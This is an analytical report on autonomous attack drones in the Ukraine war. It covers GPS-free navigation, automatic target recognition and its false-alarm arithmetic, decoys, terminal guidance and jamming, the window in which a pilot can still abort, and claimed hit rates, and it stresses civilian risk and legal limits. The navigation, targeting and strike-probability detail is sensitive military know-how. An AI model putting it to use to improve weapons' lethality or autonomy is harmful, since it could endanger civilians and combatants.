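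*SWA-PF* (2025) describes two ways to compare the camera image with the map. Template matching compares them pixel by pixel to find the best match. Feature matching picks out key points in both and looks for the same arrangement. Both methods are easier if the computer already has a rough position, since a smaller area contains fewer similar-looking places. The software in *SatFix* (2026), for example, can work out a drone's position and viewing direction from a single slanted photograph, but only within a satellite image of a region where the drone is known to be. If dead reckoning has drifted so far that the drone is outside that region, the software can't find the correct position.

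Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports that Ukrainian drones use terrain matching both near the front and on long-range strikes into Russia. Brian Streem, chief executive of Vermeer, one supplier, says a neural network compares terrain features with imagery stored on the drone. Streem calls this "one piece of 35 other things that need to work well", including the flight controller, the pressure sensors and the software that combines their readings. A matching program that does well on recorded video may still fail in flight if any of these works poorly.

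### What the tests measured

The best public test of a complete system was a 2025 contest at Erding airbase in Bavaria, run by Germany's federal agency for disruptive innovation. Nine European teams had to fly a 9 km course below 25 m without satellite navigation. Half an hour beforehand, they received a paper map showing the waypoints to within about 20 m, and a red flag marked each waypoint on the ground. Only three teams flew autonomously for more than 100 m. Some teams had tried matching camera views to satellite images, which was highly unreliable so close to the ground because the camera sees walls and tree trunks instead of roofs and treetops.

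Werner and colleagues, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, won with a different kind of map, a public height map. A laser scanner on their drone measured the heights of nearby objects, and software compared the edges of tall ones, mainly buildings and trees, with the map. On a forest flight of about 1.3 km, this reduced the position error from 53 m to 7 m. On two other flights, where odometry had drifted by less than 10 m, the correction made the position estimate slightly worse. The team had no satellite record for comparison, so it reconstructed the true path from landmarks in its recordings. None of its flights exceeded 1.4 km, and batteries or faulty hardware usually ended them, rather than drift.

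*Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (Terlizzi and Fathian, 2026) describes another way to use buildings as landmarks. The software compares their shapes and layout, rather than their appearance, with a public map of building outlines. It located all seven test flights within areas of 113 and 254 square kilometres, but only five within an area of 452 square kilometres containing up to 277,000 buildings. One of the two flights it failed to locate had the smallest error in the smaller areas, about 4 m, so a precise match in a small area doesn't guarantee that the software will find the right place in a larger one.

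In *Uavos And Mira Aerospace Validate Navai For Reliable Uas Positioning*, Mitchell reports a company test in which a drone flying at 16,000 m combined visual odometry with a stored map. At that height, the camera's view is much more like a satellite's than it is below the treetops.

The US Naval Postgraduate School and the company Rhoman Aerospace tested navigation over the Pacific Ocean, a harder surface to navigate over. Their ScanEagle, a reconnaissance drone, flew for six hours near San Clemente Island, off California, and during the flight researchers simulated the loss of GPS and of contact with the ground. Rhoman puts the drift at less than 0.5 percent of the distance flown. Łysoń (2026), in *Oślepili drona nad otwartym oceanem. Sześć godzin później wynik zaskoczył*, points out that this would still be up to 500 m over 100 km, and that nobody has said how much of the six hours the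 drone flew without GPS.

| Test | Method | Flights | Error | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spagnolo and colleagues | Camera only | Mixed real and simulated video | 2.88% of path length for the best system | Average after fitting the estimated track to the true one |
| Werner and colleagues | Odometry and a height map | Six contest flights of 0.9 to 1.4 km | 6 to 11 m, against 8 to 53 m uncorrected | Path reconstructed from landmarks |
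| Terlizzi and Fathian | Building layout | Seven flights of 0.4 to 3.2 km | 4 to 41 m when located | Distance from the true position at the end |
| Rhoman, reported by Łysoń | Visual-inertial odometry | Six hours over the ocean | Under 0.5% of distance | Company statement |

An error given as a percentage grows with the distance flown, so 0.5 percent means 5 m after 1 km and 100 m after 20 km. A good match is accurate to tens of metres at any distance. For a long flight, a buyer needs to know how often the system finds a correct match and how far it drifts between matches. Few manufacturers publish either number.

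### Snow, water, bare fields and darkness

Snow hides the paths and field edges visible in a stored summer image. Euromaidan Press notes that software without enough training on different weather may fail when snow covers the ground. Changes in season, light and viewing angle cause milder versions of the same problem. Visual odometry works better under these changes because it compares images taken a fraction of a second apart, but it has few features to track over unbroken snow.

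Both methods work less well over bare terrain. Over open ground, the Czech team's drone had few tall objects to match and relied mostly on odometry. The systems in the Ljubljana tests did badly over uniform valleys. In *Not Losing Your Way*, D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues (2026) had inspection drones drop markers or mark walls to create features for their cameras. This reduced the position error by about 35 percent, but it is of little use to a drone crossing 20 km of farmland.

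Odometry is even less reliable over water because the software treats the surface below as still, so it can register the motion of waves as motion of the drone. Rhoman says it has adapted its software to this, but it has released no detailed results for rough seas, heavy rain or night flights. Landing on a ship is a different problem because the drone needs its position relative to a moving deck. The US Navy says it has done this without GPS or a pilot, according to Seapower's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026).

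An ordinary camera captures little in darkness. A thermal camera works at night but records heat, so its picture may not resemble a daytime satellite photograph. Shelling also changes the ground by leaving craters and flattening buildings, which could defeat even a method that relies on building layout. Soldier Systems' *OKSI Introduces Odyssey GPS-Denied Module* advertises a module as working despite seasonal change, "battlefield scarring", urban destruction and total darkness. This is a vendor's claim, and a buyer should test the module in each of these conditions.

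Magnetic navigation avoids several of these problems by comparing the magnetism of the Earth's crust with a stored map. Monarrez, Lukefahr and Morishita (2021), in *ScanEagle Secondary Controller*, recommend such maps for areas without recognisable visual features, and the method needs neither daylight nor good weather. Elezhar (2026), in *‘MagNav’ Sharpens Aircraft Navigation by 89% During Four-Hour GPS-Free Flight*, reports a large gain in accuracy, but uncorrected drift builds up over four hours, so even the remaining 11 percent of the error could leave an aircraft far from its estimated position.

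### When the estimate is doubtful

Navigation software can track the uncertainty in its position estimate. The Czech team's program maintained many possible positions, moved them all according to the odometry, and favoured those where the stored map matched the laser scan. Where several places looked alike, the possible positions formed separate clusters. The program steered by the largest cluster, so it produced a single position even when another was nearly as plausible.

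Designers have to decide in advance what the drone does when it can't confirm its position. It can fly on by odometry until it reaches more distinctive ground. The Czech drone recovered in roughly this way in a test that deliberately started it with a 32 m error, which fell to about 4 m once trees came into view. The drone can also search. If the contest drone didn't see a flag where it expected one, it flew a square pattern around the spot, and if that failed, it went on to the next waypoint. Other options are to turn back, land or give up the mission. In the V-BAT test, the cheap attack drone that rain had sent off course kept flying until it recovered, while its operators watched.

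None of this helps if the software assigns high confidence to a wrong match. One of the systems in the Ljubljana tests accepted two views taken 323 m apart as a match. A false match can be more harmful than drift because it shifts the position estimate suddenly without triggering a search.

### What people still decide

People still decide where a self-navigating drone flies. They supplied the waypoints at Erding, and over the Pacific the onboard computer carried out a planned mission while the researchers could still intervene. For an attack, a planner chooses the destination, the route and any area the drone must stay inside.

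The consequences of a position error depend on how the target is chosen. If a pilot regains the video link and picks the target by eye, an error of 400 m wastes some time and battery. A drone that attacks fixed coordinates will hit the ground 400 m from the planned point. If the drone searches for its own target, the whole search area shifts by 400 m. Suppose a commander has approved a square 2 km on each side, and the drone's position estimate is off by 400 m parallel to one side. A fifth of the area it searches then lies outside the square. The recognition software may correctly identify a lorry there, on a road that the commander had excluded because civilians use it. A check that the target is inside the permitted area would not prevent the attack, because it relies on the same wrong position.

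The risk is greatest on long flights, because navigation errors have the most time to build up and the routes often cross towns. The Kyiv Independent saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let its long-range drones choose their own targets, because the drones spend too much time over Russian cities and civilians.

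## Recognising targets with onboard software

Once a drone reaches the right area, it must still find its target in the camera image. Automatic target recognition software takes over part of this job from the pilot by detecting, classifying and tracking objects in sensor data. Armed forces have long known of the idea, and according to CSIS, AI has made the software cheap enough for uses that were once too expensive.

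### Detection, classification and tracking

Detection finds the parts of an image that may contain an object of interest and usually draws a box around each. Classification labels the object in the box, for example as a tank or a lorry. Tracking links the boxes from one frame to the next, so the software can follow a moving lorry and predict where it is heading.

Each step can fail on its own. A detector can miss a tank under a tree, a classifier can label a tractor as a tank, and a tracker can slip from one object to another. Combat footage from January 2024 seems to show a tracking failure. A Russian Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Small objects are much harder to track. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection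 under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), which concerns the tracking of drones rather than vehicles, reports that the best tracker scored about 68 percent on one benchmark and 36 percent on another that had tiny targets and complex scenes.

Developers train a detector on a large set of images in which people have drawn a box around each vehicle and labelled it. A training program adjusts the detector until its own boxes and labels come close to the human ones. The detector learns whatever visual patterns go with the labels in those images. Some, such as the shape of a turret, are reliable, but others just happen to work in the training images. If every tank in them stands on mud, the detector may treat mud as a sign of a tank.

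A detector can also assign only the labels its developers gave it. If they trained it only on military vehicles and a combine harvester comes into view, it can either report nothing or label the harvester a military vehicle.

### Scores and thresholds

The software gives each box a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, for how well its contents fit the label. Someone sets a threshold, and the software reports only the boxes that score above it.

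Suppose the software gives a half-hidden tank a score of 0.40 and a rusty tractor 0.45. It will report neither at a threshold of 0.5 and both at 0.3, and no threshold will report the tank without the tractor. With a lower threshold, the software finds more targets but also raises more false alarms. Finding more targets with fewer false alarms requires better software or a better picture.

The right confidence threshold depends on how the detections are used. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, used a detector to draw boxes on training images and kept the boxes that scored above 0.35. They could accept a fairly low threshold because they then reviewed the images and corrected mistakes, a check that is missing when a drone attacks without human approval.

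A score of 0.8 means that the software is right 80 percent of the time only if someone has checked this on images like those the drone will capture. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, note that the right threshold can vary from one set of images to another. When labelling images, they accepted boxes that scored above one threshold, rejected those below a second, lower one, and trained another program to sort the rest. On a drone with a working data link, a person could judge the cases in between instead.

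Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that the company's model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. When he demonstrated it on a computer, a percentage appeared above each vehicle. Some close vehicles reached 90 percent, while those in the background scored lower. These percentages look like confidence scores. They don't show how many vehicles the model missed, or what score it would have given a non-target such as a tractor.

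### How a good detector can be wrong half the time

False alarms matter more when real targets are rare. In an invented example, a drone's camera passes over 1,000 objects, of which 20 are military vehicles and 980 are other things, such as cars, sheds and farm machines. The software detects 90 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other objects. It reports 18 real targets and about 20 false ones, so fewer than half its reports are correct.

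The same software classified about 978 of the 1,000 objects correctly, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 98 percent accurate. A program that never reported a target would be slightly more accurate, with 980 classified correctly.

Changing the threshold changes the mix of reports. The rates in this table are invented too, but the trade-off is typical of detectors.

| Threshold | Military vehicles reported, out of 20 | False reports, out of 980 other objects | Share of reports that are right |
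|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 59 | 24% |
| Middle, as in the example | 18 | 20 | 47% |
| High | 12 | 2 | 86% |

The share of correct reports also depends on where the drone flies. Over an armoured column, where half of 1,000 objects might be military vehicles, the software at the middle threshold would report 450 real targets and 10 false ones. Behind the front, where there might be 20 military vehicles among 10,000 objects, the same software would report 18 real targets and about 200 false ones, so only about one report in twelve would be right. Results from a test range full of tanks are therefore a poor guide to how accurate a drone's reports will be over a town.

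Published error rates often leave out the information needed for this calculation. For example, CSIS gives a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by sound. If this means that 1.6 percent of its alarms are false, its alarms are very reliable. If it means that 1.6 percent of harmless sounds set off an alarm, false alarms could easily outnumber real ones.

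Software can filter out some errors in video, such as a brief glint of light, by waiting until an object has scored above the threshold in many successive frames. This doesn't help with an object that keeps looking like a vehicle as the drone approaches. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, gives the example of puddles with a metallic sheen, which the software can mistake for vehicles. Trees also confuse it, and Volkov finds it most useful when the target is already burning and easy to see.

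A person who receives the 38 reports in the example can reject the false ones, though this takes time. If the drone instead attacks the first object it reports, there is a slightly more than even chance that the object isn't a military vehicle.

### Training data and how it ages

At the start of the full-scale invasion in 2022, the Avengers, Delta's recognition team, trained models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads, where Russian columns were moving. The models became much less useful after the Russian army retreated from northern Ukraine and the columns disappeared from most areas. The team then turned to drone footage, in which viewing angles, resolution and the size of objects vary far more.

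Volunteers and private companies helped label the new footage. To keep their work consistent, the Avengers wrote common rules on things such as resolution and season, and built what they call a universal military dataset. According to CSIS, approved companies can train their own models on parts of it inside a protected system. A drone maker can ask for footage that matches its own camera and flying height.

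The team tests models on a validation dataset that shares no content with the training data, because a model can do well on familiar pictures by, in effect, memorising them. If a model has learned to detect a certain Russian tank, the validation set includes that tank in other colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind an anti-drone net. This is a sensible way to test for known tricks, but it can't cover those the enemy hasn't yet tried.

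Smaller companies may have less data for training their software. The software in the ZIR kit was trained on open-source data, and public pictures of military vehicles can differ greatly from a drone's view. Most of the public photographs of camouflaged vehicles that Stein and colleagues collected were close-ups taken from the ground.

Simulation can fill part of the gap. Twist Robotics, a Ukrainian developer, trains its models in a photorealistic simulator, then adjusts them on real drones. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, describes a study in which a large set of simulated military vehicles improved a detector that had few real images to learn from. Detectors trained on simulated images still lose accuracy on real ones.

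### Recognition range and pixels

According to CSIS, the range at which Ukrainian drones recognise targets has risen from 300 m to an average of about 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions. The Institute for the Study of War, however, cites a Ukrainian manufacturer that told a reporter in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 m. The institute says this manufacturer had been testing such drones for almost two years.

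Both accounts may be true, since range depends heavily on the camera. At a distance of 1 km, a picture 1,920 pixels wide with a 30-degree field of view covers about 540 m of ground, and a tank 7 m long takes up about 25 pixels. A 90-degree view gives a pilot a better sense of the surroundings, but the same tank takes up only about 7 pixels. The drone would have to come within about 300 m for the tank to take up 25 pixels again. Many FPV drones also use cheap analogue cameras with much lower resolution.

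A Ukrainian National Guard programmer who goes by "Jack" told Euromaidan Press that detection quickly becomes less reliable when a target is only a few pixels in size. At that size, a turret and a stack of hay bales can look alike. A longer lens helps, but it covers less ground at a time, so the drone takes more time to search an area.

A range figure should also come with a description of what the software did at that distance. The defence ministry's September trial required lock-on from 500 m, but following a known vehicle at that distance is easier than finding and identifying one in an unfamiliar landscape.

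### Tests in unfamiliar conditions

The independent test that most closely resembles a drone's search for military vehicles comes from a European project whose members include research institutes and arms manufacturers. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 video frames from France and Norway. The footage showed people, civilian cars and vans, and military vehicles including T-72 tanks. It had never been public, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it.

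The detectors were scored on average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its reports are right, across all confidence thresholds. A report counts as right only if its box overlaps the correct one closely enough. Under the easier of two overlap rules, the best detector scored 27 on aerial footage, after extra training on civilian drone footage from China. This doesn't mean it found 27% of the vehicles. Under the stricter rule, no detector reached 10 for small objects seen from the air. "Small" meant less than 32 by 32 pixels, which would include the 25-pixel tank at 1 km.

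These results understate how well military software would perform, because none of the detectors had trained on military images. Some also scored lower for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box they drew around it, which hardly matters if the aim is only to find the tank. All the aerial footage came from one French site. Still, the results are good evidence that a developer can't simply download a detector and expect it to find tanks from a drone.

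A detector trained on the right kind of object can still perform poorly on images from unfamiliar collections. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a detector to find vehicles in infrared drone images. It scored 63 on new images from the collections used in training, 51 on an unfamiliar collection with similar views, and 26 on another unfamiliar collection filmed from 5 to 20 m up instead of mostly 40 to 120 m. Adding real infrared images from the new collections to the training set raised the two lower scores to 68 and 52. Where such images weren't available, the team converted colour photographs of the new scenes into greyscale and artificial infrared pictures. The best mixtures achieved 60 to 70 percent of the improvement that real images gave.

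Changing the region can have a similar effect. Fang and colleagues explain that road layouts, vehicle types, lighting and camera angles differ from place to place. Artificial images in the style of the new region improved their detectors by 4 to 23 percent compared with training on the original region alone.

In a test by Stein and colleagues, a detector trained on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle scored 87 on vehicles without camouflage and 57 on camouflaged ones. Foliage lowered the score most. When they used an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training pictures, the score on real camouflaged vehicles rose to 70, and the score on uncamouflaged vehicles did not fall. Crude black bars across the training pictures also raised the score on camouflaged vehicles, to 63, so part of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles.

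This test is only partly relevant to drones. The vehicles were close to the camera and usually easy to see, and the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. Mistaking a tank for a self-propelled howitzer lowers the score but may not matter to an attacker. From a kilometre away, camouflage could hide the whole vehicle, but the test didn't measure this.

There is less evidence on the effects of weather. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) tested several detection methods on real drone images of snow and fog, and all of them missed buses covered in snow. In dense fog, background structures could look like targets. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) describes research on fog in aerial images as limited. It cites a comparison in which training on bad-weather images generally worked better than cleaning up images before detection.

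These teams' results show that a change of height, region, weather or appearance can sharply reduce a detector's performance, and that training on suitable images recovers much of the loss. None of the teams tested the software on a Ukrainian or Russian combat drone, and the results can't be used to determine the error rate of any weapon now in use.

### Decoys and repainted equipment

Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake artillery. CSIS says AI can pick out decoys that fool the human eye, but it also lists decoys among the main obstacles for recognition software. How well software can tell a decoy from a real target depends largely on the sensor. In an ordinary picture, a good decoy has the same shape and colour as a tank, so the software may have no better label for it than "tank".

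Other sensors can reveal differences in material or heat. The test collection in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) labels metal and plastic tanks as separate classes and records them in infrared, in several bands of colour and in polarised light. A cheap attack drone usually carries one camera, while larger reconnaissance drones such as Skydio's X10D have thermal cameras that help an operator judge whether a vehicle has been running recently. Thermal images can expose an empty decoy, but a real tank that has stood still all night may be just as cold.

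Disguising real equipment can stop the software from recognising it. After Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases, Russia repainted aircraft and put tyres on them. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that this could confuse a drone carrying a stored image of the plane. Developers can add the new appearance to the training data once they have pictures of it, but the disguise may keep working until they have retrained the software and updated the drones. Zvook's team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new kind of drone, and a repainted aircraft may be harder to observe.

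A decoy usually makes the attacker waste a drone and some time. Retraining the software to recognise disguised vehicles can have a worse effect if it makes the software accept vaguer shapes, because it may then misidentify more civilian objects as military vehicles. Developers should therefore test each update on civilian vehicles and empty scenes as well as on new disguises.

### Software against tired operators

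The best argument for automatic recognition is that people make mistakes too. Pilots work under stress, often with little sleep, and search for small objects in poor video that may be delayed. Software examines every frame the same way throughout a shift. CSIS says software can detect and classify targets faster and more accurately than human operators. The Avengers use it on the footage people find hardest, such as small objects filmed from high up. However, their system can use far more computing power than a cheap attack drone can.

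An officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, however, told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots spotted, even though the developers had trained the software on footage of Russian tanks in fields. The officer expected the software to improve with time, and Hipp expects the next version of Lancelot's model to match the best pilots. The officer's account is more persuasive than a vendor's forecast, but it covers only the targets the software missed. It doesn't include how often the software found targets the pilots had missed, or how many false alarms either produced.

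A fair test would give pilots and software the same recorded flights, none of them used in training, with the picture quality and time limits of a real mission. Some pilots would be rested and others near the end of a long shift. Most of the footage would contain no target, as on real flights, and some would show decoys, wrecks and civilian traffic. The testers would need to know what each object was. They would then set the software's threshold so that it found as many targets as the pilots did, and compare the number of false alarms. A third group, of pilots working with the software, would show whether it helps them or they start to approve whatever it marks.

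Software could well do better than pilots on such a test in some settings and worse in others. It may already be better than a good pilot at scanning hours of high-altitude video for a vehicle on open ground, but worse at spotting a gun barrel in a wood. An average over both tasks would hide this difference, which a commander needs to know.

### What a label leaves out

Even perfect recognition would identify only the type of object in an image. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, which often depends on facts that a class label doesn't contain. A correct label such as "soldier" or "van" can therefore lead to an unlawful attack.

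A soldier who surrenders wears the same uniform as before but is no longer a lawful target, and this change can happen within seconds. A developer could train software to look for raised hands or a white cloth, but a soldier who is wounded, lying down or half hidden may not show either. Soldiers in Ukraine already surrender in places where they can see only drones. One Russian prisoner quoted by CSIS saw no Ukrainian soldiers before surrendering. If a drone works without a data link, there may be nobody on the other side who can see the gesture.

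A drone's camera may not be able to make out the red cross on an ambulance. In the earlier example of a 30-degree view at 1 km, a cross one metre wide takes up about four pixels, and mud or a bad angle could hide it. Armies also use armoured ambulances built on the same chassis as troop carriers, so software could recognise the chassis correctly but miss the cross that marks the vehicle as protected.

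The civilian van is harder still to recognise, because it may look exactly like one the military drives. A sharper picture doesn't show whether it carries ammunition or a family. An operator may know from earlier surveillance, radio reports or people on the ground that the van has just left an artillery position, or that villagers are using the road to flee. The operator can get it wrong too, but can wait, ask someone or decide not to attack.

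Liezenga and colleagues had to put military and civilian vehicles into a single class, "vehicle", to test detectors trained on civilian pictures. They note that a human operator would still have to judge whether a detected vehicle was a threat. Finer labels would often make that judgement easier, but they wouldn't show whether the van was a threat. If software also chooses the target, as LB.ua reports it did in the Russian strike that killed three people at a Zaporizhzhia petrol station in July 2026, no person judges that particular target before the attack.

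## The final approach and the decision to strike

On a Ukrainian attack drone with terminal guidance, the pilot usually chooses the target, and the autonomy module takes over at lock-on. The module finds the target in each new camera frame, checks whether it has moved off the drone's line of flight, and signals the flight controller to turn towards it. It repeats this many times a second until impact. Terminal guidance needs only the drone's own camera and computer, so it continues if the data link fails.

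The link is especially likely to fail on this last stretch. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 m. Even without jamming, a drone diving towards the ground can drop behind a hill or building that blocks the signal. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) writes that pilots whose drones lack guidance fly the drone higher, point it at the target and hope inertia will carry it there. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025.

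Pilots also face signal delays of two to three seconds, according to CSIS. A lorry doing 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 m in that time, so a pilot who steers at the lorry on the screen is aiming at where it used to be. The module avoids most of this delay because it gets its pictures directly from the camera.

### Following pixels or following an object

The simplest tracking software stores the patch of the picture around the pilot's mark and looks for the closest match in the next frame, without identifying what the patch shows. This takes little computing power and works on anything with enough contrast, including a bunker entrance or a particular part of a vehicle.

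A pixel tracker loses its target when the patch changes too much between frames, such as when a lorry drives into shade, turns a corner or passes behind a tree. Developers can let the software update the stored patch as the target's appearance changes, but then a bit of hedge may get into the patch. The software starts to match the hedge as well, and over a second or two the lock can slide from the lorry to the roadside. The pilot gets no warning because the software still finds a close match.

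Other trackers add recognition, in which a detector finds the vehicles in each frame and the tracker identifies the one the pilot marked. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that one of the biggest improvements in the company's software was that it could recognise a target passing through shadows or tree lines.

An object tracker fails when the detector no longer recognises the target, for example when smoke covers it or it fills the frame at close range. The tracker can also jump to a similar object. If the pilot marks one of three identical lorries, the convoy passes behind a wood, and only two lorries come out, the software may resume the attack on a lorry the pilot didn't choose. A pixel tracker would more often stay stuck on the trees and waste the drone.

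Recognition therefore makes tracking more robust but gives the software a small part in choosing the target, since it has to decide which lorry is the right one. The size of that part depends on the designer's rules for accepting a match. If the tracker accepts only a lorry close to the predicted position, it is still meant to follow the pilot's choice, but if it accepts any lorry in view after losing the first, it is choosing a new target.

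### The last chance to abort

The pilot's control over an attack changes at target selection, lock-on, link loss and impact. The last chance to call off the attack comes between selection and impact, and it can come surprisingly early. In the following example, a drone flies at 100 km/h and locks on 500 m from its target. A jammer cuts the link at 250 m. The total signal delay is two seconds, and the pilot takes one second to react.

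| Moment | Distance to target | Time after lock-on | What the pilot can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | More than 500 m | Before lock-on | Choose another target, or none |
| Lock-on | 500 m | 0 s | Adjust or abort, if the module allows it |
| Last event the pilot can act on | About 330 m | 6 s | Abort just in time |
| Loss of the link | 250 m | 9 s | Nothing |
| Impact | 0 m | 18 s | Nothing |

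For the last 12 of the 18 seconds, the pilot cannot see the target or stop the attack. If a civilian car pulls up beside the lorry ten seconds after lock-on, the strike will go ahead, even though the pilot may have chosen the target carefully and lawfully.

Newer modules can lengthen this period. DroneXL (2026), summarizing a New York Times investigation by C.J. Chivers, describes the Underdog module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. Early versions could steer a drone for the last 400 m, and by summer 2025 the fifth version of the software could do so for 2,000 m. At 100 km/h, that increases the time from 14 seconds to 72. A pilot can then lock on well before the drone reaches a jammer, and keeps control while the link lasts. But if the link fails soon after lock-on, the scene may change in the minute or more before the strike. The pilot also has to choose the target from a less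 detailed picture, because a tank that spans 25 pixels at 1 km spans only about 12 at 2 km.

Designers could make a drone break off its attack whenever the link fails. This would preserve the pilot's veto, but a jammer could then defeat the drone, and resistance to jamming is the main reason to buy the module. A fibre-optic drone avoids this dilemma, but Jajcay lists its drawbacks: the cable can snag, the drone can't easily circle a target, and in 2025 a model with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a similar radio-controlled one.

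X-Drone, another Ukrainian company, has developed quadcopters with software that can pick out and attack soldiers. According to DroneXL, a remote pilot can abort an attack that the software has chosen, but if communications fail, the drones could find and attack targets without a pilot. Chivers could not establish whether this was already happening.

A single lock-on command can also launch several strikes. InternetUA, citing an August 2026 Bloomberg report, describes a demonstration by Auterion at a farm in Maryland. The operator picked five patches of pixels on an old British tank, lifted a safety cover and pressed one button. Five drones carrying chalk instead of explosives then flew the last 200 m by themselves and hit the side of the tank one after another. In a real attack, the first explosion might make the other four strikes unnecessary, and a person would have very little time to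 stop them.

### How often guided drones hit

The most widely quoted evidence comes from interviews CSIS published in March 2025. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that terminal guidance, which CSIS treats as part of autonomous navigation, raises the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Azhnyuk reported a similar rise to the Kyiv Independent, from 20 to 80 percent, based on preliminary data from one brigade that used The Fourth Law's products.

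| Source | Without guidance | With guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews with soldiers and companies |
| The Fourth Law, in Kyiv Independent | 20% | 80% | Founder's account of one brigade |
| Bumblebee drone, in DroneXL | Not given | Over 70% | Sales pamphlet |
| Jajcay | 43% | Not given | One team's own records |

CSIS says that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. This matches only the cautious end of its ranges, a rise from 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent. A rise from 10 to 80 percent would be eightfold. The gain is smaller for highly skilled operators, who CSIS reports succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without guidance. For them, a success rate of 70 to 80 percent would be 1.4 to 2.7 times their unguided rate. The Fourth Law's general claim for its module was a two- to fivefold improvement, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine’s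 AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality*. The brigade's fourfold gain is in the upper part of that range.

These accounts omit how many attacks the percentages are based on and whether the guided and unguided drones had comparable targets, pilots and weather. If a brigade gives its first modules to its best crews, or saves them for clear days and large vehicles, the modules will look better than they are. In mid-2025 Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, told Euromaidan Press that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. If so, comparing last year's unguided drones with this year's guided ones would instead understate the modules' benefit.

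The success rate also depends on which attacks are counted. A manufacturer may count only drones that reached lock-on, while a commander cares about every drone launched. If a third of the drones are lost before lock-on and 75 percent of the rest hit, the success rate per launch is 50 percent.

The success rate in Jajcay's records depends heavily on how success is defined. The team counted a sortie as successful only if the drone reached the intended target, hit it and exploded, which happened 43 percent of the time. In about another 10 percent of sorties, the drone hit but the warhead failed, and counting those hits would raise the rate to about 53 percent. The 43 percent rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent when the team included missions it had to decline because of weather, faults or jamming. All these figures are for the same drones and pilots, without any AI guidance.

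The records also allow a rough check on CSIS's higher figures. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of the team's sorties, and 43 percent of all sorties succeeded, or about 62 percent of those not jammed. If guidance had cancelled out all enemy jamming and changed nothing else, the team would have succeeded about 62 percent of the time. To reach 70 or 80 percent, the software would also have had to prevent many of the misses and crashes, and it could do nothing about dud warheads. Some of the jammed drones must also have been lost before the pilot had found anything to lock on to. Most of the targets had already been hit by another weapon, so they were probably easier than average.

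A large improvement is therefore believable, especially for ordinary pilots facing heavy jamming, but 80 percent looks more like a result from favourable conditions than an average for the whole front.

### How many drones it takes

If every drone has the same chance *p* of hitting, independent of the others, one hit takes an average of 1/*p* drones. That is ten drones at 10 percent and 1.25 at 80 percent. The rise in the success rate given by CSIS would thus reduce the average from between 5 and 10 drones to about 1.3 or 1.4.

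A commander who needs to be fairly sure of a hit has to set aside more drones than the average. The last column shows how many give at least a 90 percent chance of a hit.

| Chance of a hit | Average drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 22 |
| 20% | 5 | 11 |
| 43% (Jajcay's team) | 2.3 | 5 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 2 |

CSIS says that guided drones can often achieve an objective with one or two per target, rather than eight or nine. Using eight or nine drones per hit implies a success rate of 11 to 12.5 percent, which is near the bottom of CSIS's 10 to 20 percent range but within the 10 to 15 percent that frontline operators gave CSIS for most FPV missions. Using one or two implies a rate of 50 to 100 percent, which is too wide a range to offer much support for the 70 to 80 percent figure.

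The formula is too optimistic when failures have a common cause. If a jammer or fog defeats the first drone, it will probably defeat the second. One hit may not be enough either. According to DroneXL, a Russian armoured vehicle with anti-drone protection kept moving after one Bumblebee hit it in April 2025, until a second immobilised it. At a hit rate of 75 percent, two hits require an average of 2.7 drones.

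### Moving targets

Pilots' most specific complaint concerns moving vehicles, which are also among the hardest targets to hit by hand. A drone flying at 100 km/h needs 45 seconds to catch a lorry that is 500 m ahead and driving away at 60 km/h. If the lorry is coming towards the drone, they meet in about 11 seconds. A chase gives the pilot or the software more time to correct mistakes, but also more time for the link to fail. A lorry crossing from the side is harder still to hit, because the drone has to keep correcting for the lorry's sideways movement.

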